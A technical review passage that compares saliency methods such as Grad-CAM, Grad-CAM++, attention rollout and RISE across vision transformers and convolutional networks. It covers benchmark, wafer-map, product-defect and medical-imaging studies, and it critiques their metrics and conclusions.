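$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,\,b}A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

Grad-CAM++ did about as well as Grad-CAM in the Pointing Game on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but on ViT-B/16 it scored 0.49, worse than a random point.

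| Model | Pointing Game | Energy-Based Pointing Game | Max-Sensitivity, main run | Median, second implementation | Undefined maps out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 | 2.03 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.74 | 0.77 | 78 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0 |
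| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 10 |

The collapse on ViT-B/16 is partial. Its heatmaps still put 44% of their intensity on the object, compared with 18% for a random map, although their highest point is often elsewhere. The instability also varies widely between images. In the second implementation, one image scored 523, while the median was about 2.

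Nishankar and colleagues blame the denominator of the second formula, which can come close to zero. If the second derivative is 1 and the sum with the third derivatives is −1.99, the factor is 1/0.01 = 100. If the sum is −2.01, the factor is −100. A tiny change in the image can therefore turn a large positive weight into a large negative one. They argue that this happens mainly when every patch can attend to every other patch, because the sum has many terms whose signs vary. Swin limits attention to windows, so each position has few neighbours and the denominator should stay away from zero.

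The scores fit this account, but it can't explain the stability on Swin-B. The heatmap there comes from the last feature map, after all the attention, so no attention windows lie between that map and the score. The only remaining steps are an average and a linear layer, whose second and third derivatives are exactly zero, so the formula would give 0/0. Attention in Swin's last stage is also as global as ViT's at this image size.

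The way the software calculates the factors suggests another cause. The pytorch-grad-cam library, used in the main run, doesn't compute second and third derivatives. It uses the square and the cube of the ordinary gradient *g*. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, the factor then becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + S g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + S g}$$

where *S* is the sum of the channel's activations over all positions. Since only positive gradients count, the denominator can approach zero only if *S* is negative. That can't happen on ResNet-50, whose last map comes out of a ReLU.

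It can happen on Swin-B, but it should be rare. With a pooled linear readout, *S* times *g* is exactly what the channel adds to the class score, so one channel out of 1,024 would have to lower the score by 2 on its own.

On ViT-B/16, the gradient also depends on how much attention a patch gets. Take a channel whose activations sum to −20 and whose typical gradient is 0.002. The denominator is 2 − 0.04 = 1.96, which is harmless. A patch with 50 times as much attention could have a gradient of 0.1, which would make the denominator 2 − 2 = 0. If this is the cause, Grad-CAM++ fails because its target layer comes before an attention step and has negative activations. A flat transformer that pools its final tokens should then be stable, but this can't be tested with the benchmark's models.

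MaxViT-S needs another explanation because its target map comes after the last attention step. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients, so it produces a blank heatmap when the remaining channels have mostly negative activations at every position. This could explain the 78 undefined maps, though Nishankar and colleagues attribute them to global attention.

Blank maps can also distort the Pointing Game. Quantus, the benchmark's metrics library, counts a hit if any pixel with the heatmap's maximum value is on the target, according to *Playing the Network Backward*. All pixels in a blank map share the maximum value, so a blank map always scores a hit. The main run's Energy-Based average was 0.43. If 78% of its maps had been blank and included, the average could not have exceeded 0.36, even if all the others were perfect. The main run must therefore have had fewer blank maps than the second, or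 left them out of the average.

### Linear attention in EfficientViT

Grad-CAM's lowest scores on both localisation measures came from EfficientViT, where the heatmaps often highlighted corners and background. Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, designed this model to process large images quickly. (Microsoft researchers gave the same name to an unrelated model, which the benchmark doesn't include.)

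In ordinary attention, the softmax exaggerates the differences between the products of queries and keys. EfficientViT instead sets negative entries of the queries and keys to zero and uses their products directly:

$$\text{softmax: } \exp\!\Big(\frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \mathrm{ReLU}(q_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k_j)^\top$$

In both cases, the model divides the results by their sum to get attention weights. Without the softmax, it can combine all keys and values once and reuse the result for every query. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square.

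The drawback of linear attention is that it is less concentrated. If three tokens have similarity scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives them weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while linear attention gives them 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Cai and colleagues note that this makes the model weak at capturing local detail. To compensate, they added small convolutions to each block and ran attention on tokens that combine 5 by 5 neighbourhoods. They used attention only in the last two of the model's four stages.

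Nishankar and colleagues think linear attention causes the bad heatmaps because it connects every cell to the whole image and so spreads the features too evenly. As evidence, they measured how much total feature strength varied between cells in 20 images. The standard deviation was 0.29 of the mean on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin.

Grad-CAM locates objects well on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, whose final cells can also depend on the whole image, so that dependence can't be the problem by itself. The lack of concentration is a more plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect because a cell's total strength doesn't determine what Grad-CAM shows. For example, an object cell with channel values (1, 0) and a background cell with (0, 1) are equally strong, but Grad-CAM separates them perfectly if only the first channel has a positive weight and the second has zero weight.

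EfficientViT's heatmaps are also sharply concentrated, though evenly spread features would seem more likely to give faint, diffuse ones. The heatmaps scored about 0.75 on the benchmark's measure of concentration, where higher means more concentrated, while the highest Grad-CAM score on any other model was 0.71. Something else must be turning the even features into a sharp peak in the wrong place.

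### A nonlinear layer before the pooling

The model's code contains another possible cause. *"EfficientViT" by MIT and MSResearch 実装と解説*, a Japanese guide to the two models of that name, includes a printout of the layers in timm's EfficientViT-B1. The classification head passes the last feature map through a convolution that raises the number of channels from 256 to 1,536, then through normalisation and a nonlinear activation, before averaging over the positions and classifying.

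The benchmark's target layer is the map before this head. The path from there to the class score is

$$y^c = f\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,\,j}\varphi(W A_{ij} + b)\Big)$$

where *W* and *b* stand for the convolution and normalisation, *φ* is the activation function and *f* is the classifier. The guide's version of the code uses Hardswish for *φ*, a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves values above 3 unchanged and turns values below −3 into zero. The slope of *φ* differs from cell to cell, so the gradients differ as well, and Grad-CAM's averaging loses information. The layers inside *f* can't cause this, because they come after the pooling.

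An error of this kind can make the object dark and the background bright. Suppose a map has one channel and four cells. The three background cells have an activation of 4, and the object's cell has an activation of −4. One unit in the head computes *φ*(A), another computes *φ*(−A), and the score is the average of *φ*(A) + 2*φ*(−A) over the four cells.

| Cell | Activation | Contribution to the score | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
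|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each background cell | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Object | −4 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The object's cell contributes more than any other, but the background cells' gradients outweigh its gradient when Grad-CAM averages them. The average is 0.0625, a positive weight, so the object, whose activation is negative, disappears from the map. HiResCAM would give the correct contributions here.

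The printout proves that Grad-CAM is inexact at this layer, but not that the error is large enough to explain the failure. It comes from an older version of timm than the one used in the benchmark, and it covers only B1, though B2 is a larger model of the same design.

Moving the target to the output of the activation inside the head would help separate the two causes, because it would make the averaging harmless. If the heatmaps then moved onto the objects, the head was the cause, but if they stayed in the corners, the features themselves would be the more likely cause. Nishankar and colleagues didn't run this test.

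Other methods find the object on EfficientViT. On B2, 57% of VarGrad's intensity fell on the object, compared with 27% of Grad-CAM's. Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records the drop in the class probability, scored 0.88 in the Pointing Game. The model therefore seems to depend on the object, and the failure is specific to heatmaps from the last feature map. Both explanations are compatible with these results.

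### Faithfulness scores close to zero

Nishankar and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness, with little success. For Faithfulness Correlation, they replaced 224 pixels at a time, recorded the change in the model's output, and correlated it with the heatmap's total value on those pixels. They repeated this 20 times per image. The average scores for all methods and models were between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

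The settings make such a result likely. An image of this size has 50,176 pixels, so each replacement affected less than half a percent of them. Correlations over 20 unrelated pairs of numbers vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The individual images' scores had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, so they look like pure noise. Grad-CAM's averages of −0.001 on ViT-B/16 and 0.033 on Swin-B therefore don't show which heatmaps are more faithful.

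Faithfulness Estimate, which covers 448 pixels at a time, gave a wider range of scores. For Grad-CAM they hardly agree with localisation:

| Model | Energy-Based Pointing Game | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-S | 0.60 | −0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.013 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.052 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.39 | 0.149 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.114 |

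MaxViT-S has the best localisation in the benchmark but the worst Faithfulness Estimate, and both EfficientViT models do better on faithfulness than Swin-B. The measure may be too noisy to compare architectures, since its differences between methods were not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). This explanation is simpler than taking the scores literally, which would mean that EfficientViT's corner highlights mark evidence the model uses.

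### Which rankings carry over

Nishankar and colleagues also tested whether a method that does well on one architecture does well on the others. They ranked the methods on each model by Pointing Game score and compared the rankings for every pair of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.35, where unrelated rankings would give about 0, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from the saturated metric. Eight methods score between 0.92 and 0.98 on ResNet-50, so their order depends on a handful of images. The Energy-Based scores, available for six gradient and Grad-CAM methods, show a different pattern. Their rankings correlate at 0.82 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, at 0.99 between ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and at −0.09 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Six methods is a small sample, but in this set the rankings differ mainly between EfficientViT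 and the other three models, not between flat and hierarchical transformers.

Differences between the models can't be attributed to architecture alone, because they range from about 9 million parameters (EfficientViT-B1) to 88 million (Swin-B), and Nishankar and colleagues used them as published instead of training them all the same way. They therefore limit their conclusions to where methods fail and don't interpret the size of the gaps. They ran the random parts of the tests with a single seed and didn't break the results down by object size, so the averages could hide problems with small objects. ViT-B/16 is the only flat model, so its good result shows that Grad-CAM can locate objects on a flat grid, but not how often it does.

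## Wafer maps and product defects: architecture type against readout

Jia and colleagues used Swin to test whether Grad-CAM depends on convolutions or on the readout, which is how a model computes its class score. Swin is a transformer with a pooled readout, so Grad-CAM should work well on it if the readout is what matters. But on images of silicon wafers, Grad-CAM ranked pixels barely better than chance on all four models they tested, including two convolutional networks. A smaller study of product photographs supports using Grad-CAM on Swin more strongly.

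### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues propose that a heatmap's faithfulness is limited by its "structural distance from the model's native decision mechanism". They call this the native-readout hypothesis. The distance depends on how directly the method reads the signal that the classifier uses and how fine its grid is.

They treat attention rollout on a ViT as direct because it reads the attention matrices, and Grad-CAM as less direct because it reconstructs importance from gradients. But rollout ignores the values that attention averages, so it is less direct than they suggest.

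The hypothesis predicts that rollout on a ViT will be more faithful than Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, and that Swin will behave like the convolutional networks. It also predicts that the differences between models will shrink if the same method is applied to all of them and does not use their internals.

### Four models trained on wafer maps

A wafer map is a picture of a silicon wafer that shows which chips passed their tests. The pattern of failed chips, such as a ring or a scratch, can point to a fault in the factory. Jia and colleagues used 172,000 maps from the WM-811K dataset, with eight defect patterns and a ninth class for maps without one. They resized the maps to 64 by 64 pixels and kept wafers from the same production lot together when they split the data.

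They trained four models from scratch, each with three random seeds. One model was a ResNet18 with CBAM, a module that reweights channels and positions. One Swin run failed to learn, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the nine per-class accuracies) of 23.4%, so they replaced its seed.

The deletion test covered 198 maps per seed, 22 from each class. It set pixels to zero in 20 steps. The insertion test started from an all-zero image.

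| Model | Heatmap | Balanced accuracy | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |

The least accurate model had by far the most faithful heatmaps. The faithfulness ranking stayed the same on the 140 maps that all four models classified correctly, so the model's lower accuracy doesn't explain the result. Rollout also had the best Deletion AUC in eight of the nine classes. The exception was the class in which nearly the whole wafer has failed, where there is little to locate.

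### A random order does about as well

Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on one seed per model, deleting the pixels in random order. They also ran Grad-CAM on the ViT.

| Model | Heatmap | Deletion AUC | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| ViT-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 |
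| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM was close to chance on every model. Its best result was on Swin, where it beat the random order by 0.035, but its insertion score there was slightly worse than random (0.448 against 0.453).

The insertion scores provide another check. Both tests set missing pixels to zero, so inserting pixels from the top of the ranking down produces the same images as deleting them from the bottom up. An uninformative ranking should therefore get about the same score on both tests. Over all three seeds, insertion exceeded deletion by 0.48 for rollout, but by only 0.05 for Grad-CAM on Swin and 0.04 on ResNet18. On DenseNet121, insertion was 0.01 lower than deletion.

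Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM was no better than random on the two convolutional networks. They still describe Swin as "Grad-CAM compatible" and place its score between those of the ViT and the convolutional networks. But Grad-CAM performed near chance on Swin and both convolutional networks, so these results are not evidence that it suits any of them. The heatmaps' correlation with the positions of failed chips was also about the same on all three: 0.04 for Swin and ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for rollout.

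### Four cells and a bright corner

Swin's final map has only 2 by 2 cells for a 64-pixel image. The standard ResNet18 and DenseNet121 also shrink each side of the image by a factor of 32, which gives the same map size, although Jia and colleagues state the size only for Swin. Each ViT patch covers about 0.4% of the image, or 4 by 4 pixels, which gives a grid of 16 by 16 cells.

Four cells can't outline a ring or isolate a cluster at the wafer's center, because these patterns fall equally on all four quarters. They could still show which quarter contains a compact defect. Deleting that quarter first would remove all the evidence within the first 25% of the pixels, so the Deletion AUC should be about 0.25 or less.

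Grad-CAM did much worse than that on localised clusters, scoring 0.548 on ResNet18, 0.619 on Swin and 0.745 on DenseNet121. Rollout scored 0.246. Some clusters probably cross the border between quarters, but the coarse grid is unlikely to fully explain the low scores, so the heatmaps must often have highlighted the wrong quarter.

The example heatmaps, from one wafer per class, suggest the same. ResNet18's heatmaps had nearly the same bright spot in the upper left corner for all nine classes. DenseNet121's spot was usually in one of the lower corners, although the two networks were equally accurate.

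One likely reason is that each of the four final cells can depend on the whole wafer. The class score depends only on their average, so training does little to keep the evidence near the defect. If the evidence for a scratch on the right is in the upper left cell, even an exact heatmap will be bright there.

Rescaling can exaggerate the effect. Jia and colleagues stretched each heatmap so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. Suppose the four cells have almost equal values:

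| Cell | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upper right | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Lower left | 0.97 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0.97 | 0 |

A 3% difference becomes a bright spot in one corner of the heatmap. If the network's upper left cell is always slightly stronger, for instance because of how the convolutions treat the image's edges, the same spot appears in every wafer's heatmap.

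The choice of target layer adds smaller errors. For Swin, Jia and colleagues used the output of the last stage, before the final normalisation. For DenseNet121, they used the last dense block, which comes before a normalisation and a ReLU in the standard model. Grad-CAM is approximate at both layers. But it was no better than chance on ResNet18 either, where it should be exact, so these errors can't be the main cause of the poor results.

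A network with fewer pooling steps would show how much the grid matters. *CBAM-enhanced lightweight CNN for wafer map defect classification* describes one with only two convolution and pooling stages. If each stage halves the grid, a 64 by 64 pixel wafer map would end up as 16 by 16 cells. The developers judged that the network's Grad-CAM highlights matched the defect shapes, but this visual comparison is weak evidence of faithfulness.

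### The blank heatmap on the ViT

Jia and colleagues took the Grad-CAM heatmap from the last encoder layer of a ViT that classifies from its class token. The gradient there is zero, so the heatmap should be blank, as it is in the one example they show. They call this expected "for a non-CNN architecture", but the cause is the target layer, so the ViT's Grad-CAM score of 0.492 is not evidence about flat grids.

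The deletion test removes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them. A blank heatmap gives every pixel the same value, so the software has to break the ties arbitrarily, and a score near chance is unsurprising. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients weren't zero at the target layers of ResNet18 and DenseNet121, but they don't report doing so for the ViT.

This also undermines their estimate of why rollout did better. They tested the class token's attention in the last block alone, which scored 0.367, or 0.125 better than Grad-CAM's 0.492. They attributed about 42% of rollout's lead to this gain from reading attention directly, and another 52% to combining all 12 layers. But if the Grad-CAM map was blank, the 0.125 only measures how much better last-layer attention is than an arbitrary order. The benefit from combining layers still stands because it doesn't depend on the Grad-CAM score.

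### RISE as a control

RISE needs only a model's outputs for randomly masked images, so it can produce heatmaps for all four models in exactly the same way. A pixel's importance is the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

*I* is the image, $M_i$ is one of *N* masks with values from 0 (covered) to 1 (visible), *f* is the class probability, λ is a pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the image by the mask.

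Suppose an image has two halves, and the model's probability for "scratch" depends on which of them is visible:

| Visible | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.9 |
| Left only | 0.8 |
| Right only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The left half's importance is 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8, and the right half's is 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2.

RISE masks an image with a coarse grid of random cells, which it enlarges smoothly and shifts by a random distance. Petsiuk and colleagues chose this over masking pixels separately because tiny changes to separate pixels can make a network's output jump, and because there are far too many per-pixel masks to sample well. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image, each made from an 8 by 8 grid in which every cell had an even chance of being visible.

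The Deletion AUC fell to 0.091 on ResNet18, 0.093 on the ViT, 0.096 on Swin and 0.130 on DenseNet121. All four models therefore depend on particular pixels, which a heatmap can locate. This supports Jia and colleagues' conclusion that the differences in the main test came from the heatmap methods, not from what the models had learned. It also shows that the deletion test separates good rankings from bad ones on these models, so an insensitive test didn't cause Grad-CAM's near-chance results.

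RISE has an advantage because it measures almost the same thing as the test. It builds its map by setting parts of the image to zero, and the test then sets pixels to zero. Its masks were also much finer than Grad-CAM's 2 by 2 map, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Grad-CAM's gradients from the effect of its coarse grid.

The result contradicts the strict form of the hypothesis. RISE doesn't use the model's internals, yet it was more faithful than rollout, which supposedly has the shortest distance. Jia and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is about the relative order of the models, and that native readout is a principle of compatibility that doesn't guarantee the best result. This is a much weaker claim than a limit on faithfulness.

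### Blurring instead of zeroing

The order of the models changed when Jia and colleagues blurred the deleted pixels. The scores are for one seed per model.

| Model | Heatmap | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With zeros, rollout on the ViT was clearly best. With blur, ResNet18 came first, and the two transformers came last with almost equal scores.

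For wafer maps, replacing deleted pixels with zeros makes more sense than blurring them. Zero marks the empty background around the wafer, so setting a failed chip to zero removes it. Blurring mixes the chip with its neighbours, and a compact cluster of failures may survive as a fainter patch in the same place. A heatmap that marks the cluster precisely then gets little credit, because the evidence remains after deletion.

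In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in photographs. They could often still roughly tell what was in an image after blurring all of it. Jia and colleagues report no random order for the blur test, so it is unclear whether any of the four heatmaps beat chance there. The reversal shows that the ranking depends on the fill, but Grad-CAM on ResNet18 may still be unfaithful.

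*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that the deletion metric favours sharp heatmaps, while the insertion metric favours spread-out ones. As its heatmaps became finer, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. That change in deletion is far smaller than rollout's lead on the wafer maps, and rollout was also ahead on insertion, so sharpness alone can't explain the lead.

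### How models react to missing patches

A deletion score also depends on how a model reacts to damaged images. Suppose an image has five equally important patches and three models use them differently. The table shows the class probability as the patches disappear.

| Model needs | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five patches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
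| As many as possible | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any one patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The patches are interchangeable, so every heatmap gets the same score on a given model. The scores still range from 0.1 to 0.9.

Real models differ in this way. In their 2024 conference paper *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 by 7 patches and blurred all but a few. They searched for the smallest sets of visible patches that kept at least 90% of the model's original confidence. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

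| Model | Type | Patches in a smallest set | Smaller sets that kept half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 7.3 | 297 |
| Swin-T | Hierarchical transformer | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Flat transformer | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Flat transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 5.8 | 468 |

Swin and the ordinary DeiT lose confidence gradually, like the second model in the example. ResNet50 and the distilled DeiT depend more on particular combinations of patches, though they may have several combinations to fall back on.

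Jiang and colleagues trained a version of Swin with smaller windows, then replaced its layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks use. The count fell from 4,276 to 943 although the model still used attention, so attention wasn't the main cause. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction, because it rescales each channel separately.

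Such differences make Deletion AUCs hard to compare between models. The random order gives some idea of their size. On the wafer maps, Swin's heatmap scored 0.046 better than ResNet18's in the single-seed comparison, but its random order also scored 0.023 better. About half of Swin's lead could therefore come from how the model responds to missing pixels.

The problem can be severe in photographs. Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet-50 often switched to classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They then tested heatmaps from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on partly covered images. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 changed the network's predictions about as often as removing random patches.

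On a small ViT, the same test clearly separated the model's own heatmaps from random ones. The team removed the patches' tokens instead of painting over them, so the model received no black squares. Even with black squares, the ViT's predictions changed less than ResNet-50's. Training ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing largely fixed the test for it, but produced a different model from the one the heatmaps were meant to explain. Dropping tokens is harder in Swin because its windows and merging steps need a complete grid.

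### Photographs of defective products

Jia and colleagues ran a second, exploratory study on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of products and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors. All four models started from ImageNet weights and classified each item as good or defective. The images were 256 pixels wide, so Swin's final map had 8 by 8 cells instead of 2 by 2. The study used one seed and 200 defective test images.

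The table adds the difference between insertion and deletion, which should be near zero for an uninformative ranking.

| Model and method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference | RISE deletion | RISE insertion | RISE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.433 | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.019 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.400 | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.218 |
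| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.273 | 0.938 | 0.937 | −0.001 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.085 | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.136 |

On deletion, Grad-CAM beat RISE on Swin and both convolutional networks, while RISE beat rollout on the ViT. Jia and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that Swin behaves like a convolutional network. The insertion scores show a different pattern, with RISE slightly ahead of Grad-CAM on ResNet18 and Swin but behind rollout on the ViT.

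The differences favour their reading. RISE's high insertion score on ResNet18 means little, since the model was almost as confident when the pixels RISE ranked most important were removed first. Grad-CAM's ranking made a large difference on all three models, including Swin. Jia and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly ordered pixels for these photographs, and a heatmap that always highlighted the middle of the picture might also do fairly well. Even so, this is much better evidence for Grad-CAM on Swin than the wafer maps provide.

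The finer final map may have helped, but the pretrained weights, the type of image and the task also changed. Running Grad-CAM on enlarged wafer maps would test the effect of the grid's resolution more directly.

RISE worked well on wafer maps but failed on ResNet18 and DenseNet121 here. Jia and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models differ more in what they have learned. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to find damage may treat a blank patch as damage. If the model scores nearly every masked photograph as defective, RISE gives all its masks about the same weight, and their average is mostly noise.

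Finer masks, with 16 by 16 cells, worsened RISE's Deletion AUC on Swin from 0.709 to 0.855 (lower is better). However, finer masks have many more possible patterns and so need more samples, and Jia and colleagues don't report using more masks.

The ViT's rollout maps overlapped the marked defects best, with an average intersection over union of 0.244, compared with 0.102 for Grad-CAM on Swin and 0.141 on DenseNet121. The evaluation counted the brighter half of each heatmap as highlighted, which narrows the range of scores. For a defect that covers 10% of the picture, a random map would score about 0.09 and a perfect one only 0.20. Rollout therefore located defects much better than Grad-CAM, even though its ranking had little effect on the model's output. This may be partly because rollout marks whatever receives attention, whether or not it counts towards the predicted class.

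### Hierarchy or readout

Jia and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's compatibility with a model depends on the model's readout, not on whether it uses convolutions or attention. Elsewhere they attribute compatibility to "spatial hierarchy", which is a separate property. Their experiments don't separate the effects of the two, because Swin, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 have both a hierarchy and a pooled readout, while their ViT has neither.

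The photographs support the narrower point that a model doesn't need convolutions for Grad-CAM to work. Jia and colleagues didn't run Grad-CAM on the ViT for these photographs, so they don't show that it fails on a flat grid.

They recommend Grad-CAM for models with hierarchical feature maps and attention rollout for ViTs that classify from a class token. Both recommendations need checking in each case, because Grad-CAM was near chance on wafer maps and rollout did worse than RISE in the deletion test on photographs. Their advice to compare every heatmap with a random order and with RISE, and to state what fill replaces the deleted regions, is much better supported.

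Retraining the small ViT with pooled patch tokens would separate the effect of readout from the effect of hierarchy. Wafer maps would suit this experiment because RISE heatmaps have already located pixels there that the ViT's predictions depend on.

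## Medical images: heatmaps checked against lesions and clinicians

Studies of medical images reach opposite conclusions about Grad-CAM on vision transformers. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM located the disease better on convolutional networks than on flat transformers. On blood cells and breast ultrasound, its most faithful heatmaps came from a flat transformer, and those from Swin were less faithful. Differences between the studies in target layer, pretraining, lesion size and metric could account for much of the disagreement.

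### Collapsed lungs outlined by hand

Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023) report the clearest result against flat transformers in *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*. They took nine models with ImageNet weights and trained them to recognise pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, in 224-pixel chest X-rays. The dataset includes hand-drawn outlines of the affected area for nearly every patient.

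Qiu and colleagues rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted its average brightness outside the outline from its average brightness inside. A random heatmap would score about 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 0.186 |
| VGG-19 | 83.2% | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.6% | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 0.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 0.142 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6% | 0.183 |
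| ViT, small | 85.8% | 0.052 |
| ViT, base | 86.2% | 0.081 |
| ViT, large | 84.4% | 0.051 |

All six convolutional networks scored higher than all three ViTs. Neither exact weights nor grid size can explain this. VGG-16 scored highest even though Grad-CAM's weights are only approximate there, and ResNet-101 scored almost the same with a 7 by 7 map as VGG-16 did with a 14 by 14 map.

The target layer might explain part of the gap. For the ViTs, Qiu and colleagues used the final block "before the classification token is processed", which could mean a layer before or after the last attention step. If the layer came after that step, the heatmap weights may come from the class token alone. The rescaling could also contribute, because one token with a very high value would make the rest of the map look dark.

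The team also measured what share of the highlighted area fell inside the outline, averaged over many brightness thresholds. ResNet-101, the best convolutional network, scored 3.2%, and the ViTs scored 1.5% to 1.7%. In the collapsed-lung X-rays that Cedro and Chlebus used, the marked area covers 1.4% of the image on average. If the lesions in this study were of similar size, the ViT heatmaps were hardly better than chance, and ResNet-101's were a little more than twice as good as chance.

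### A lung cancer study without scores

In *Seeing Isn’t Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) concludes that Grad-CAM highlights tumours in most convolutional networks but is much less faithful on ViT-B/16, and attributes the drop to "non-local attention behavior". The published results don't support this conclusion.

Panboonyuen trained ViT-B/16 and four convolutional networks on 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients, labelled normal, benign or malignant. The study defines scores for localisation, faithfulness and consistency but gives no values for them. Panboonyuen also doesn't state which ViT layer the heatmaps came from or who drew the tumour outlines that the localisation score requires.

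The evidence is heatmaps for ten slices, five of them malignant, and it favors the ViT. Panboonyuen describes the ViT's heatmaps as the most precise, the ResNets' as diffuse, and DenseNet-161's as concentrated at the edge of the image, although the ViT did highlight the background in one normal slice. These heatmaps don't show that Grad-CAM works worse on the ViT, but ten slices are too few to show that it works better.

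The study didn't test whether non-local attention was a cause. Researchers could test this by training the same ViT with attention limited to local windows, as Shi and colleagues did with photographs, and comparing the heatmaps.

Even the classification results need some caution. Panboonyuen divided the slices 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets but did not state whether all slices from one patient were kept in the same set. With about 11 slices per patient, the training set could have included slices from most of the test patients.

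### Blood cells and breast ultrasound

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Swin with three flat transformers: ViT-B/16, DeiT-Tiny, and a small ViT pretrained without labels using DINO. They used two datasets, one with 17,092 microscope images of eight types of blood cell and the other with 780 breast ultrasound images labelled normal, benign or malignant.

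They measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion, on 520 cell pictures and 117 ultrasound images. They did not score the heatmaps against outlined lesions. These are the Grad-CAM results, with the difference between insertion and deletion added:

| Model | Cells, deletion | Cells, insertion | Difference | Breast, deletion | Breast, insertion | Difference |
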